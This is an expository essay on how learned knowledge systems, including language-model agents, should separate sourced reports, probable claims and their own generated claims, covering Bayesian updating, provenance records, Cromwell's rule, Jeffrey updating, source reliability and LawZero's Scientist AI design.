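# Certain facts, probable facts and self-generated claims in learned knowledge systems

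## What separates a certain fact, a probable fact and a generated claim?

A computer system that learns holds content it received from a document, a sensor or a person, and content it worked out or made up itself. It can easily lose track of which is which. Suppose on Monday a system reads in an official register that a certain bridge opened in 1931, and stores the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931." On Thursday somebody asks about a second bridge, which the system has no record of. It produces a plausible year from the look of the steelwork and stores "The bridge opened in 1934." A month later, the two stored sentences have the same form, and nothing shows that the first was read and the second guessed.

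Official registers can contain guesses too. The 1995 coding guide for the US Federal Highway Administration's *National Bridge Inventory (NBI)* called for a best estimate wherever the year of construction was unknown. So a year in the register may be an engineer's guess from decades ago, written in the same four-digit format as a known year.

"Certain" and "probable" describe how confident the system is in a claim, while "generated" describes where the claim came from. Confidence and origin vary separately, so the three categories can't be ranked on one scale with certain facts at the top and generated claims at the bottom.

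### Confidence: credence and Bayes' rule

Credence, the usual measure of confidence, is the probability that a system or person assigns to a claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. A certain fact has a credence of 1, and a probable fact has a lower one. Philosophers dispute whether anything a system learns about the world deserves a credence of exactly 1.

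Credences change when the system makes an observation, which here means anything it treats as given, such as a sensor reading, a program's output or the words on a page. The standard way to change them is conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks into two steps. The system first sets to zero the credence of every possibility that the observation rules out. It then multiplies the credences of the remaining possibilities by a common factor, so that they add up to 1 again. Because the factor is common, a possibility that was twice as credible as another remaining possibility stays twice as credible. According to the handbook entry *Conditionalization*, the idea behind the rule is that what we come to believe on learning that something happened should match what we already believed on the supposition that it would.

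For a single claim H and an observation E, conditioning comes down to one line, Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

P(H | E) means the probability of a claim H given an observation E. The LessWrong explainer *Bayes' rule* states that the odds on H after observing E equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable E is if H is true than if H is false.

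Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through a test for something with a prior probability of 0.005. The test is positive with probability 0.99 if it is present and 0.02 if it is absent, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50. That result raises the odds from about 1:200 to only about 1:4.

For the first bridge, suppose the system gives 1931 a credence of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, before it checks the register. Assume the register would list 1931 with a probability of 0.98 if the bridge opened that year, and 0.001 if it opened in another year. The second probability is so low because a mistaken entry could show any of dozens of years. If the register lists 1931, the likelihood ratio is 980, which raises the odds to 980 to 19, or about 52 to 1, and the credence to 0.98.

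The observation in this calculation is that the register lists 1931. This is a report: a source made a claim, which may or may not be true. The system can be practically certain of the report and assign a probability of 0.98 to the year being correct.

A careless travel blog would raise the credence much less. If its likelihood ratio is 10, the same starting odds become 10 to 19, which is a credence of only 0.34.

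### Origin: provenance

A stored claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for such records, builds them from entities (the things with a history), activities (what produced or used them) and agents (whoever bears responsibility, including running software). For the first bridge, the entity is the stored sentence, the activity is the reading of a register page, and the record links the sentence to the register's entry and the agency behind it. For the second bridge, the activity is the system's own guessing, so the record traces the sentence back only to the system.

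A generated claim is a statement the system produced itself, by inference, by summary, or by sampling, which means drawing one of several probable continuations of a text. An inference or a summary may be based on excellent sources, but it is still generated because no source asserted it in that form.

An honest record is hard to write because, as Moreau and Missier point out, an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a system may have had the register page open when it produced the year of the second bridge, but this does not establish whether the page influenced the answer.

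The two measures together form a grid of possible cases. The credences for the two years that came from sources follow from the earlier calculations, if the third bridge also starts at 0.05. The guess has an illustrative credence of 0.15.

| Stored claim | Origin | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| The first bridge opened in 1931 | Report from an official register | 0.98 |
| A third bridge opened in 1926 | Report from a careless blog | 0.34 |
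| The first bridge turned fifty in 1981 | The system's inference from the register entry | 0.98 |
| The second bridge opened in 1934 | The system's guess | 0.15 |

The register doesn't mention the bridge's fiftieth birthday; the system calculated it from the opening year. The birthday falls in 1981 if and only if the bridge opened in 1931, so the two claims must have the same credence. Discounting every claim the system generated would therefore give the birthday too little credence. Trusting every claim found in a document would also be a mistake, because it would include the blog's.

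Biologists have for years used a database that separates the kind of evidence for a claim from the claim's reliability. In the Gene Ontology, a shared collection of statements about what genes do, every statement has a code for the kind of evidence behind it. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six families, which run from experimental evidence through the statements of authors and curators to annotations that software generated automatically. The *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* on the project's wiki warns against reading the codes as a ranking, because they "are not statements of the quality of the annotation" and some methods within one family give more trustworthy results than others.

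The history of automatic annotations supports this warning. They had a reputation for being unreliable, but over successive data releases they became about as reliable as annotations that curators inferred from evidence other than experiments in the primary literature. They came to deserve more confidence even though they were still produced automatically.

### Why one number cannot hold both

The definition suggests that a well-chosen credence cannot replace the provenance record. Titelbaum's chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* explains that ascribing a belief to someone describes how she takes the world to be, and implies no particular level of justification. Credence is a similar kind of attitude. A credence of 0.98 describes the probability the system assigns to the claim, but not the reason for assigning it.

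Omitting the reasons matters as soon as the next piece of evidence arrives. Suppose a store holds only the opening years of two more bridges, each at 0.9. One year came from a county register, and the system inferred the other from a dated photograph. The system then finds both years on a travel site that copies its years from the county register.

For the bridge whose year came from the register, the web page adds no evidence. The system has already counted the register's entry, and a copy would show the same year whether the entry was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.9. For the bridge whose year came from the photograph, the copy brings in the register for the first time. If an entry in this register has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds go from 9:1 to 180:1, and the credence should rise to 0.994. A system that kept only the 0.9 for each claim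 cannot work out which update applies to which bridge.

Figures stop being probabilities if they also show a claim's origin through reserved bands, for example by letting reports go up to 1 but capping generated claims at 0.9. The claim that the first bridge opened in 1931 would keep its 0.98, while the generated claim that it turned fifty in 1981 would get 0.9, even though neither can be true without the other.

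The Dutch book argument, a standard one in the field, shows how this kind of incoherence can lead to a guaranteed loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with a credence of 0.98 in a claim should accept a price of $98 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. Our system would then pay $98 for a bet that the bridge opened in 1931, and another $10 for a bet that it did not turn fifty in 1981. Exactly one of the two bets pays out, whatever year the bridge opened, so the system spends $108 to get $100.

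The scheme's bands give two different probabilities to the same state of affairs, since the bridge has only one opening year. Some philosophers object that a sure loss is only a practical problem and doesn't show what is wrong with the beliefs as beliefs. That is a reasonable objection to the sure-loss argument in general, but it doesn't justify the bands, because their probabilities are inconsistent whether or not anyone bets on them.

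An ideal Bayesian reasoner would not need provenance labels. It would hold a credence for every combination of possibilities, including "the register lists 1931" and "the travel site copies the register", and could calculate from these that the site adds no evidence. The objection to numbers therefore applies only to storing a single number for each sentence. But fifty yes-or-no statements already have more than a quadrillion combinations, and practical systems hold far more than fifty statements. In a system that stores sentences one at a time, a provenance record is a simple substitute for the part of the ideal calculation that is too large to carry out.

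### Where a system keeps its claims

Many learned knowledge systems now run on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. It writes by choosing one of these, adding it to the text, and repeating the calculation on the longer text.

The weights are the numbers that govern this calculation, and a large model has billions of them. A training program sets them by running through an enormous body of text and adjusting them a little at a time, so that the pieces that actually came next receive a higher probability. Whatever a model retains about the first bridge after training is in the weights, usually spread over many of them, and ordinary training does not record which document it came from.

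The context is the text available to the model as it writes. It includes the instructions, the user's question, any supplied documents, and the model's own output so far. Claims in the context last only as long as the text stays there. Supplied and generated claims also mix: once the model has written "1934", that claim sits a few lines below the register page, and the model's next calculation uses both.

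An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take many steps towards a task, for example by searching the web or running code. A context has a limited size, so developers often give an agent an external memory made up of files or a database. The program saves notes there and copies them into later contexts. A database can record each note's provenance in a source column, but the developer has to add the column and the program has to fill it in correctly.

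None of these places contains ready-made credences. The model does compute probabilities, but they are for the next piece of text and would have to be converted into a credence about the bridge. A wrong year may be a very probable continuation because hundreds of web pages repeat it, and the right year may look improbable because the model divides its probability between "1931" and "the early thirties".

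The same guess can end up in the context, in memory and in the weights. For example, the model writes its guess of 1934 into the context, the agent's program saves it to memory, and a developer later trains a new model on the agent's notes, which puts the guess into the weights.

The builder of such a system therefore has to decide whether a newly learned fact gets a probability of 1 or a value just below 1 that later evidence can still change. The builder also has to keep the system's own output from counting as evidence. The guess about the second bridge began at 0.15. If the system retrieves that guess from memory next month, treats it as a register entry and applies the register's likelihood ratio of 980, its credence in 1934 rises above 0.99 even though nobody has looked anything up.

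## Should a newly learned fact be stored with probability one?

When a system conditions on an observation E, the probability of E becomes 1, because P(E | E) is defined as P(E and E) divided by P(E), and P(E and E) equals P(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two changes in every update. First, the credence in E rises from a value between 0 and 1 to exactly 1. Then the credences in other claims change by inference. Bayes' rule covers the second change but does not determine which statements should be given probability 1.

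For the first bridge, only "the register lists 1931" rose to probability one, and the year itself stayed at 0.98. A builder who wants a simpler store might store the year with probability one too. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is entitled to do that, and about what should happen if the fact later turns out to be wrong.

### The case for certainty

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), "If anything is to be probable then something must be certain." A claim is probable given some evidence. If that evidence is only probable too, it needs evidence of its own, and Lewis thought the chain had to end in something certain. For him, that was immediate experience. He thought a person could be wrong that there is a red cloth in front of her, but not that something looks red to her.

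Lewis's certainties are too few to include a bridge's opening year. Timothy Williamson allows many more in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), where he argues that a person's evidence is everything she knows. Anything she knows has probability one on her evidence because it is part of that evidence. By probability he means how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which can differ from how confident anyone feels. He also holds that people can lose evidence. If someone hears enough misleading testimony against something she knows, she may stop knowing it, and its probability on her remaining evidence can then be less than one.

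Isaac Levi also argued that people can be certain of something and later give it up. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, places him in the tradition of American pragmatism and describes his contributions as typically built on distinctions. The relevant distinction here is between being certain of something now and being unable to revise it later. For example, an engineer calculating a bridge's safe load from the recorded grade of its steel doesn't treat any other grade as a serious possibility while she calculates. She can still accept that next year's inspection might give her a reason to reconsider the grade.

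Certainty also makes long chains of reasoning easier. If a conclusion depends on twenty independent facts, each with a credence of 0.999, the probability that all twenty are true is 0.98. For a thousand facts it is only 0.37. Storing every fact with probability one avoids this decline, but it also assigns probability one to the claim that none of the thousand facts is wrong, which is implausible for most real databases.

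### Why a credence of one never moves

Suppose several records have led the system to a credence of 0.999 that the first bridge opened in 1931. It then consults three archives with independently compiled lists, and all three contradict that date. Assume that each archive would do so with probability 0.05 if 1931 is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. Each contrary report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

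The odds on 1931 start at 999 to 1. Dividing them by 19 three times gives, in turn, about 52.6, 2.77 and 0.146, which correspond to the credences in the top row below.

| Starting credence | After one contrary report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.735 | 0.127 |
| 0.999999 | 0.99998 | 0.9996 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row would stay the same with stronger reports or with more of them. To prove this, let P(H) = 1, and let E be any observation with a probability above zero. Then:

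1. P(not-H) = 0, because the probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1.
2. P(E and not-H) = 0, because a combination of two things cannot be more probable than either of them.
3. P(E and H) = P(E), because E occurs either with H or without it.
4. P(H | E) = P(E and H) / P(E) = 1.

If E has a probability of zero, step 4 divides by zero and conditioning is undefined. A system that stores H with probability one will therefore either keep that probability despite contrary evidence or have no rule for handling the evidence.

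The same result appears on the log-odds scale, which replaces a probability P with the logarithm of P/(1 − P), so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm), a credence of 0.999 is 30, and each contrary archive subtracts 12.8, which leaves 17.2, then 4.4, then −8.4. As P approaches 1, the log-odds grow without limit because 1 − P approaches zero. A fact stored with probability one therefore has infinite log-odds, which remain infinite after subtracting 12.8.

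Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* uses the log-odds scale. On this scale, raising a probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels of evidence, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, and reaching 1 would take infinitely strong evidence. Yudkowsky proposes excluding 0 and 1 from the probabilities, much as infinity is excluded from the integers. He acknowledges that probability theorists would then have to rederive the theorems that rely on all the possibilities adding up to 1.

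The choice of scale can't settle the matter, because certainty is the ordinary number 1 as a probability and infinite as odds. The objection to storing a fact at probability one is that later evidence can't change it, which is true on both scales. The essay also gives the observation a probability of one. In its worked example, Yudkowsky rolls a die, hears a bell and updates on having heard it, without allowing for the possibility that he misheard. His argument is strong against giving "the bridge opened in 1931" a probability of one, but weaker against giving it to the observation "the register lists 1931".

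The statistician Dennis Lindley called the older, milder version of this advice Cromwell's rule, under which only logical truths and falsehoods should be given a prior probability of 1 or 0. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley advised his readers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He thought one in a million would be enough, but that readers who assigned zero would not change their minds even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

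Certainty about one fact can also damage a system's other beliefs. Suppose the system estimates how reliable each archive is. It gives an archive a 0.9 probability of being careful, with a 5% error rate, and a 0.1 probability of being careless, with a 50% error rate. If the system is certain that the year is 1931, it must count a contradiction as a proven error, and its probability that the archive is careful drops from 0.9 to 0.47. The same happens with every other archive that disagrees. If the system had instead given 1931 a probability of 0.999, it would also lower its reliability estimates at first, but as contradictions accumulated, the probability of 1931 would fall and those estimates would recover.

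A program can store a probability of one by accident. The common 32-bit format for decimal numbers has no value between about 0.99999994 and 1, so it rounds probabilities close enough to 1 up to 1. Starting from even odds, six agreeing reports with a likelihood ratio of 19 each raise the credence enough for this to happen, and later evidence cannot change it. Storing the log-odds instead avoids the problem.

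### Jeffrey updating

Cromwell's rule applies to prior probabilities, but ordinary conditioning can turn a moderate prior into a 0 or a 1 in a single step. Suppose a stranger picks one of three coins at random, two of them fair and one with heads on both sides. After three heads in a row, an observer's credence that it is the double-headed coin should rise from one third to 0.8. A single tail then takes that credence to 0. If the observer misread the coin, no later run of heads can correct the mistake.

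Richard Jeffrey developed a rule for learning from uncertain observations. He called it probability kinematics, and others call it Jeffrey updating. In his 1965 example, which Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) call the canonical one in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems to be green, but in that light it could be blue or even violet. She isn't certain of any colour, so she can't condition on one, but she has still learned something about the cloth.

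Jeffrey's rule takes her new probabilities for the colours as its input and works out the rest. If the possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on exclude each other and cover every case, then for any claim A:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + P_old(A | E₂) × P_new(E₂) + …

Suppose that before looking at the cloth she gives green, blue and violet probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the glimpse changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let A be the claim that the cloth came from a certain mill, with a probability of 0.8 if it is green, 0.3 if blue and 0.1 if violet. Her credence in A rises from 0.46 to 0.58, whereas conditioning on green would have raised it to 0.8. Because violet still has a probability of 0.1, she can condition on it later if daylight shows that the cloth is violet.

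The rule applies only if the glimpse does not change the probability of any claim given each colour (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982, *Updating Subjective Probability*). If the candle also shows a coarse weave typical of the mill, the probability of the mill given green is no longer 0.8, and the formula gives the wrong result.

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the possibilities gets a new probability of 1, and it needs the same condition. Jeffrey writes in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that conditioning is the right method when the learner fully believes the statement she conditions on and its relevance to every other statement is unchanged. He objected that an observation rarely or never justifies full belief. According to a review of his last book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, conditioning models learning as taking in a proposition the learner can already represent,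 whereas Jeffrey models it as an event that changes her credences, with or without such a proposition.

Diaconis and Zabell illustrate the point with a radio broadcast of Shakespeare, read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. A listener may be fairly confident that she heard Olivier but unable to list the vocal features that convinced her. They write that demanding such a list would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

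They also give a case in which the new information is easy to put into words. A surgical team has assigned probabilities to the eight possible patterns of success and failure in its next three operations. A colleague then mentions that another hospital has performed the procedure 100 times, with 80 successes. This is relevant, but it isn't one of the eight patterns or any combination of them. With Jeffrey's rule, the team can assign new probabilities to zero, one, two and three successes, then divide each probability among the patterns with that number of successes in the same proportions as before.

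Alternatively, the team could expand its set of possibilities to include what the colleague said, and condition on that. Diaconis and Zabell call this retrospective conditioning. They think it could be very difficult psychologically, because the team must work out what it would have thought of such a report before hearing it.

### Lewis against Jeffrey

Jeffrey rejected Lewis's dictum and later described his own position as "it's probabilities all the way down". Lewis worried that a chain of merely probable evidence has nothing to rest on. One way to make this precise is to suppose that each claim has probability 0.9 if the claim supporting it is true, and that the chain never ends. Multiplying 0.9 by itself forever gives zero, which seems to show that nothing could be probable.

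But that multiplication leaves out the possibility that a claim is true even though its support is false. If a claim has a probability of 0.9 when its support is true and 0.2 when its support is false, its overall probability is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the support. Repeating the calculation along an ever longer chain gives a probability that approaches two thirds, whatever the starting value. So the regress doesn't make probability impossible. Lewis could still ask what justifies the 0.9 and the 0.2, which the calculation takes as given. Jeffrey's theory starts from the probabilities a person already has and doesn't try to derive them from something firmer.

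Part of the dispute is easy to settle for a computer, because it always receives a definite input. A camera produces an exact grid of pixel values, and a program can treat that grid as certain without treating the colour of the cloth as certain. But to condition on the grid, the program would need the probability of that exact grid if the cloth is green, and the same for blue and violet. Developers often have no usable model of these probabilities. Instead they have an image classifier, a program trained to turn pictures into probabilities, whose output might be "green, 0.6". That output looks like the input to Jeffrey's rule, but it may not mean the same thing.

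### Where the input probabilities come from

A Jeffrey input is the learner's final opinion after seeing the evidence. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) quotes Chan and Darwiche's account, in which this probability depends on both the strength of the evidence and what the learner believed beforehand. Two people with the same eyesight can therefore look at the same cloth by the same candle and correctly arrive at different probabilities that it is green, if their prior beliefs differ.

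The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a method, known as virtual evidence, that keeps the two separate. The learner states as a likelihood ratio only how strongly the glimpse favours each possibility, and Bayes' rule combines this with her prior. Jacobs compares the methods on a medical test with an uncertain result. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease, and Pearl's method gives 3%.

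Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of them and for 5% of everyone else. A nurse glances at a blurred result and reports "80% positive". Read as a Jeffrey input, this means that the nurse, having taken everything into account, gives the result a 0.8 probability of being positive. The probability of disease is 0.154 given a positive result and 0.001 given a negative one, so the overall probability of disease is the weighted average, about 0.12.

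In Pearl's method, "80% positive" means that what the nurse saw is four times as probable if the result is positive as if it is negative. Positive results are rare, with a prior probability of 0.059, so the glimpse raises the probability of a positive result to 0.20. The probability of disease is then about 0.03. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different readings of "80% positive", and the nurse could have meant either.

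Munk and colleagues found the same ambiguity in physical measurement. They imagine timing a falling ball and recording 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. This could mean that the true time is probably within that range, or that the clock's readings scatter by that much around the true time. They recommend Jeffrey's rule for the first interpretation and virtual evidence for the second, and their experiments show that choosing the wrong one can lead to very different conclusions. They also prove that some Jeffrey inputs don't fit the model they are meant to update. In such cases, they suggest it may be better to change the model or get better data.

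The two methods also differ in whether the order of evidence matters. If one glimpse sets the probability of green to 0.8 and a later glimpse sets it to 0.6, Jeffrey's rule leaves it at 0.6. If the glimpses are reversed, the probability ends at 0.8. Likelihood ratios give the same result in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

The order of updates doesn't always matter under Jeffrey's rule, as Diaconis and Zabell show with a criminal case. Four suspects, a, b, c and d, are equally likely to be the thief. Suspects a and b are left-handed, and a and c are women. One piece of evidence sets the probability of a left-handed thief to 0.8, and another sets the probability of a woman to 0.7. In either order, the final probabilities are 0.56 for a, 0.24 for b, 0.14 for c and 0.06 for d. Diaconis and Zabell prove that order is irrelevant exactly when updating on each question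 leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. That holds here because half of the left-handed suspects are women, and so are half of the right-handed ones.

If a were the only woman, the order would matter. Taking handedness first would leave b at 0.2, and taking it second would leave b at 0.1.

This may be reasonable for a person. Her second opinion about the cloth already takes the first glimpse into account, so it should replace the first opinion. A classifier that sees one photograph at a time has no access to earlier evidence, and a program that copies the classifier's output into Jeffrey's rule discards that evidence. Likelihood ratios are a safer way to pass evidence between separate components.

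Likelihood ratios handle the order of updates correctly, but they need protection against double counting. If a program processes the same photograph twice by mistake, a likelihood ratio of 4 is applied twice and becomes 16. Jeffrey's rule would set the probability of green to 0.6 both times, which does no harm.

Levi vigorously criticized Jeffrey's theory. Diaconis and Zabell think Jeffrey thoroughly rebutted him, but a builder still has to decide where the inputs come from. Jeffrey's formula correctly updates all the other beliefs when the probability of green changes. It doesn't determine whether the glimpse justified 0.6 or 0.9.

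### How to withdraw a certain fact

Williamson's and Levi's accounts are also incomplete. Both allow a certain claim to become uncertain again, but the proof above shows that conditioning can never do this. Each account needs something besides conditioning to determine when a claim loses its certainty and what its probability should be afterwards.

Williamson holds that a claim stops being evidence once the person no longer knows it. This works as a theory of what evidence is, but a program can't apply it as a test. People can only know what is true, so if a system stored "the bridge opened in 1931" and the bridge really opened in 1934, that entry was never evidence in Williamson's sense. The system was mistaken about its own evidence from the start, and nothing in the store distinguishes that entry from real knowledge.

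Levi treated withdrawing an accepted claim as a decision with its own rules. He allowed it in two situations, when an observation accepted through a trusted routine contradicts something already accepted, and when a rival theory looks promising enough to consider without assuming it is false. In choosing what to give up, he thought, a person should lose as little valuable information as possible.

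Williamson and Levi largely agree on what probability a claim should have after it loses its special status. Williamson starts from a fixed initial set of probabilities and conditions it on whatever evidence remains. Levi similarly thinks that a person is committed in advance to certain probabilities for each set of accepted claims she might hold, including smaller sets. In both theories, the uncertainty the claim had without its special status has to be available somewhere.

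A program needs that uncertainty even to decide when to withdraw a fact. Suppose a builder stores facts with probability one and adds a rule that three contrary reports reopen any of them. If each report has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability of three contrary reports about a true fact is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But the probability that a reopened fact is wrong also depends on how many of the stored facts are wrong.

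If a system stores a million facts, of which 999,000 are true and 1,000 are false, and checks each against three archives, about 857 of the false facts will meet three contrary reports, and about 125 of the true ones will do so by chance. A fact that sets off the alarm is therefore true with probability 125/982, or 0.127. The system with a starting credence of 0.999 reached the same figure by ordinary updating. Interpreting the alarm thus requires the 0.999 that the stored probability of one was supposed to replace.

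### Choosing between one and almost one

A builder can still use a probability of one as a working setting. The system then reasons as if 1931 were the only possible year, which keeps its calculations short. It also stores the original 0.999 and logs every contrary report that arrives in the meantime. When it withdraws the fact, it restores the 0.999 and updates on the three logged reports, which lowers the probability to 0.127. It must also revisit everything it concluded from 1931, including that the bridge turned fifty in 1981 and that any archive that disagreed was less reliable. Truth maintenance systems, which record what each conclusion depends on, automate much of this work.

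The other option is to store the 0.999 and update it as soon as each report arrives. The system then never has to withdraw anything and needs no special rule to detect problems. But it has to carry a small uncertainty through every calculation, and the builder has to choose the number carefully. A fact stored at 0.999 falls below even odds after three contrary reports of the kind described above, while one stored at 0.999999 takes five.

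Any extra nines in a stored probability should therefore be based on a count of errors. If a builder checks about 3,000 randomly chosen entries against a reliable standard and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. To justify 0.999999 in the same way, she would have to check about three million entries without finding a mistake.

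## What does a system learn when a source tells it something?

As with the register entry, a system can be certain that a source made a claim and still doubt the claim. Suppose a county newsletter reports that the first bridge closed for repairs in 1962. The system's credence in this claim depends on what it believed beforehand and on how often the newsletter is right about such things.

### How far one report moves a credence

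Two numbers describe the newsletter's record. The hit rate, h, is the probability that it reports X if X is true. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports X if X is false. If p is the system's credence in X before it sees the newsletter, Bayes' rule gives:

P(X | the source said X) = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

With a prior of 0.2, a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that a reported claim is true is 0.19/0.23, or 0.826. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 200 are true, and the newsletter reports 190 of them. It also reports 40 of the 800 false ones. So 190 of its 230 reports are true, or 82.6%.

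The system needs the probability of the closure given the report. The newsletter's "95% reliability" is the probability of the report given the closure, so it does not justify storing X at 0.95.

When the newsletter reports a closure, the update depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which is 19 here. A newsletter that ignores most closures might have a hit rate of 9.5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and its report would still raise the credence to 0.826. But silence lowers the credence from 0.2 to 0.013 when the newsletter reports 95% of closures, and only to 0.185 when it reports 9.5%.

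Judea Pearl's virtual evidence, the method that turned a nurse's glimpse of a blurred test result into a likelihood ratio of 4, uses the same arithmetic. It amounts to inventing an observation that is 19 times as probable if X is true as if X is false, and then conditioning on that observation as certain. A newsletter's report is already an observation, so there is no need to invent one. Virtual evidence is more useful when a person or a program supplies only the strength of the evidence. But if the ratio of 19 comes without a source, a program can't use it to tell whether it is counting the same evidence twice.

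### Copies and hearsay

Suppose a guidebook also says that the bridge closed in 1962. If its author checked independently, with the same error rates as the newsletter, the odds on X rise by another factor of 19 and the credence reaches 0.989. "Independently" means that someone who already knew whether the bridge closed could not predict the guidebook's report any better by reading the newsletter. If the author copied the newsletter, the guidebook adds no evidence, like the travel site that copied the county register, and the credence stays at 0.826.

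Often the system can't tell whether the author copied. Let c be the probability that she did, and assume that otherwise she checked for herself. The likelihood ratio of her agreement is then:

[c + (1 − c) × 0.95] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.05]

| What the guidebook does | Likelihood ratio | Credence in X |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, certainly independent | 19 | 0.989 |
| Agrees, 10% chance of copying | 6.6 | 0.969 |
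| Agrees, 50% chance of copying | 1.9 | 0.898 |
| Agrees, certainly copied | 1 | 0.826 |
| Says the bridge stayed open | 1/19 | 0.2 |

Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the ratio from 19 to 6.6, because a copyist would always repeat the newsletter's mistake, while an independent author would make the same mistake only 5% of the time. The last row assumes that the guidebook always takes a position on the question. An author who disagrees with the newsletter can't have copied it, so her report counts in full and cancels the newsletter's.

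A report is also weaker evidence when it is secondhand. Suppose the newsletter had written that an engineer said the bridge closed. Assume that the engineer has the 95% and 5% rates, and that the newsletter prints this attribution with probability 0.95 if he said it and 0.05 if he didn't. If the bridge did close, the attribution appears with probability 0.905, which is the sum of the case where he said so and the newsletter printed it (0.9025) and the case where he didn't but the newsletter printed it anyway (0.0025). If the bridge stayed open, the same calculation gives 0.095. The ratio is about 9.5, so the credence rises from 0.2 to only 0.70. If the record left out the engineer, the system would use a ratio of 19 instead.

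### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

Nobody has measured the error rates of most newsletters. *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, treats a source's reliability as another unknown that the system learns about along with the facts. In the book's basic model, an unreliable source acts as a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth.

Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.8 to the newsletter being reliable, with the 95% and 5% rates, and 0.2 to it being a randomiser that reports any claim half the time. Averaged over both possibilities, the hit rate is 0.86 and the false-alarm rate is 0.14. The report then raises the credence in X from 0.2 to 0.61, rather than to 0.83. It also lowers the probability that the newsletter is reliable from 0.8 to 0.65, because a reliable newsletter would seldom print a claim that was probably false.

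A later check changes both numbers again. If an independent archive with known rates of 95% and 5% confirms the closure, the credence in X rises to 0.97 and the probability that the newsletter is reliable rises to 0.86, higher than at the start. If the archive contradicts the newsletter, the two figures fall to 0.07 and 0.33. The newsletter's next surprising claim would then raise credence from a prior of 0.2 to only 0.32, compared with 0.61 when the newsletter had a clean record.

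The system can make these adjustments only if it records which source each claim came from. It also has to recognise when sources have copied one another. Ten websites that did so agree perfectly, and a system that treated them as independent sources would rate all ten as reliable.

A system can't distinguish good sources from consistently bad ones by their agreement alone. Two independent sources that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no questions, and so will two that are each wrong 95% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the system needs either a prior assumption that sources are mostly right or some facts it has checked another way.

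### LawZero's Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is the most detailed current design built on the difference between a report and its content. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing it as an alternative to ordinary language models. Those models learn to imitate what people write, including the false claims people make and the goals they pursue by writing.

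In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and any context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

The training data first goes through a step that LawZero calls contextualization. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio used the earlier name "truthification", because the step turns text full of doubtful claims into a list of true statements. If the developers aren't sure that a sentence is true, they record that somebody wrote it.

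Definition 3.22 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues allows exactly two kinds of record. A factual observation contains a directly measured value, the output of an executed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time. Anything that isn't clearly a measurement, computation or proof counts as a communication act by default. In his talk, Bengio put claims in scientific papers in this category, along with tweets.

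Communication acts also let the system represent sentences that are neither true nor false. "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" makes a claim about the world, even though "Hello!" alone doesn't. Similarly, philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true, but they can all agree on whether a particular person said it. Bengio and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to statements with a definite truth value, so they don't promise that the Predictor will find the right answer in ethics.

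Definition 3.4 sets out what training does with the records. Every statement has a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An observation is a statement whose variable somebody has observed to be 1, and the dataset Dₙ is a sequence of n such observations. The ideal answer to a query y is then:

Pₙ(y) = P₀(y | Dₙ)

P₀ is a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours models with shorter descriptions. Pₙ is the posterior, the result of conditioning P₀ on the whole dataset. Conditioning gives every record a probability of one. When the record is of a communication act, it is certain that the source made the report, but what the report says may still be false, as with the newsletter.

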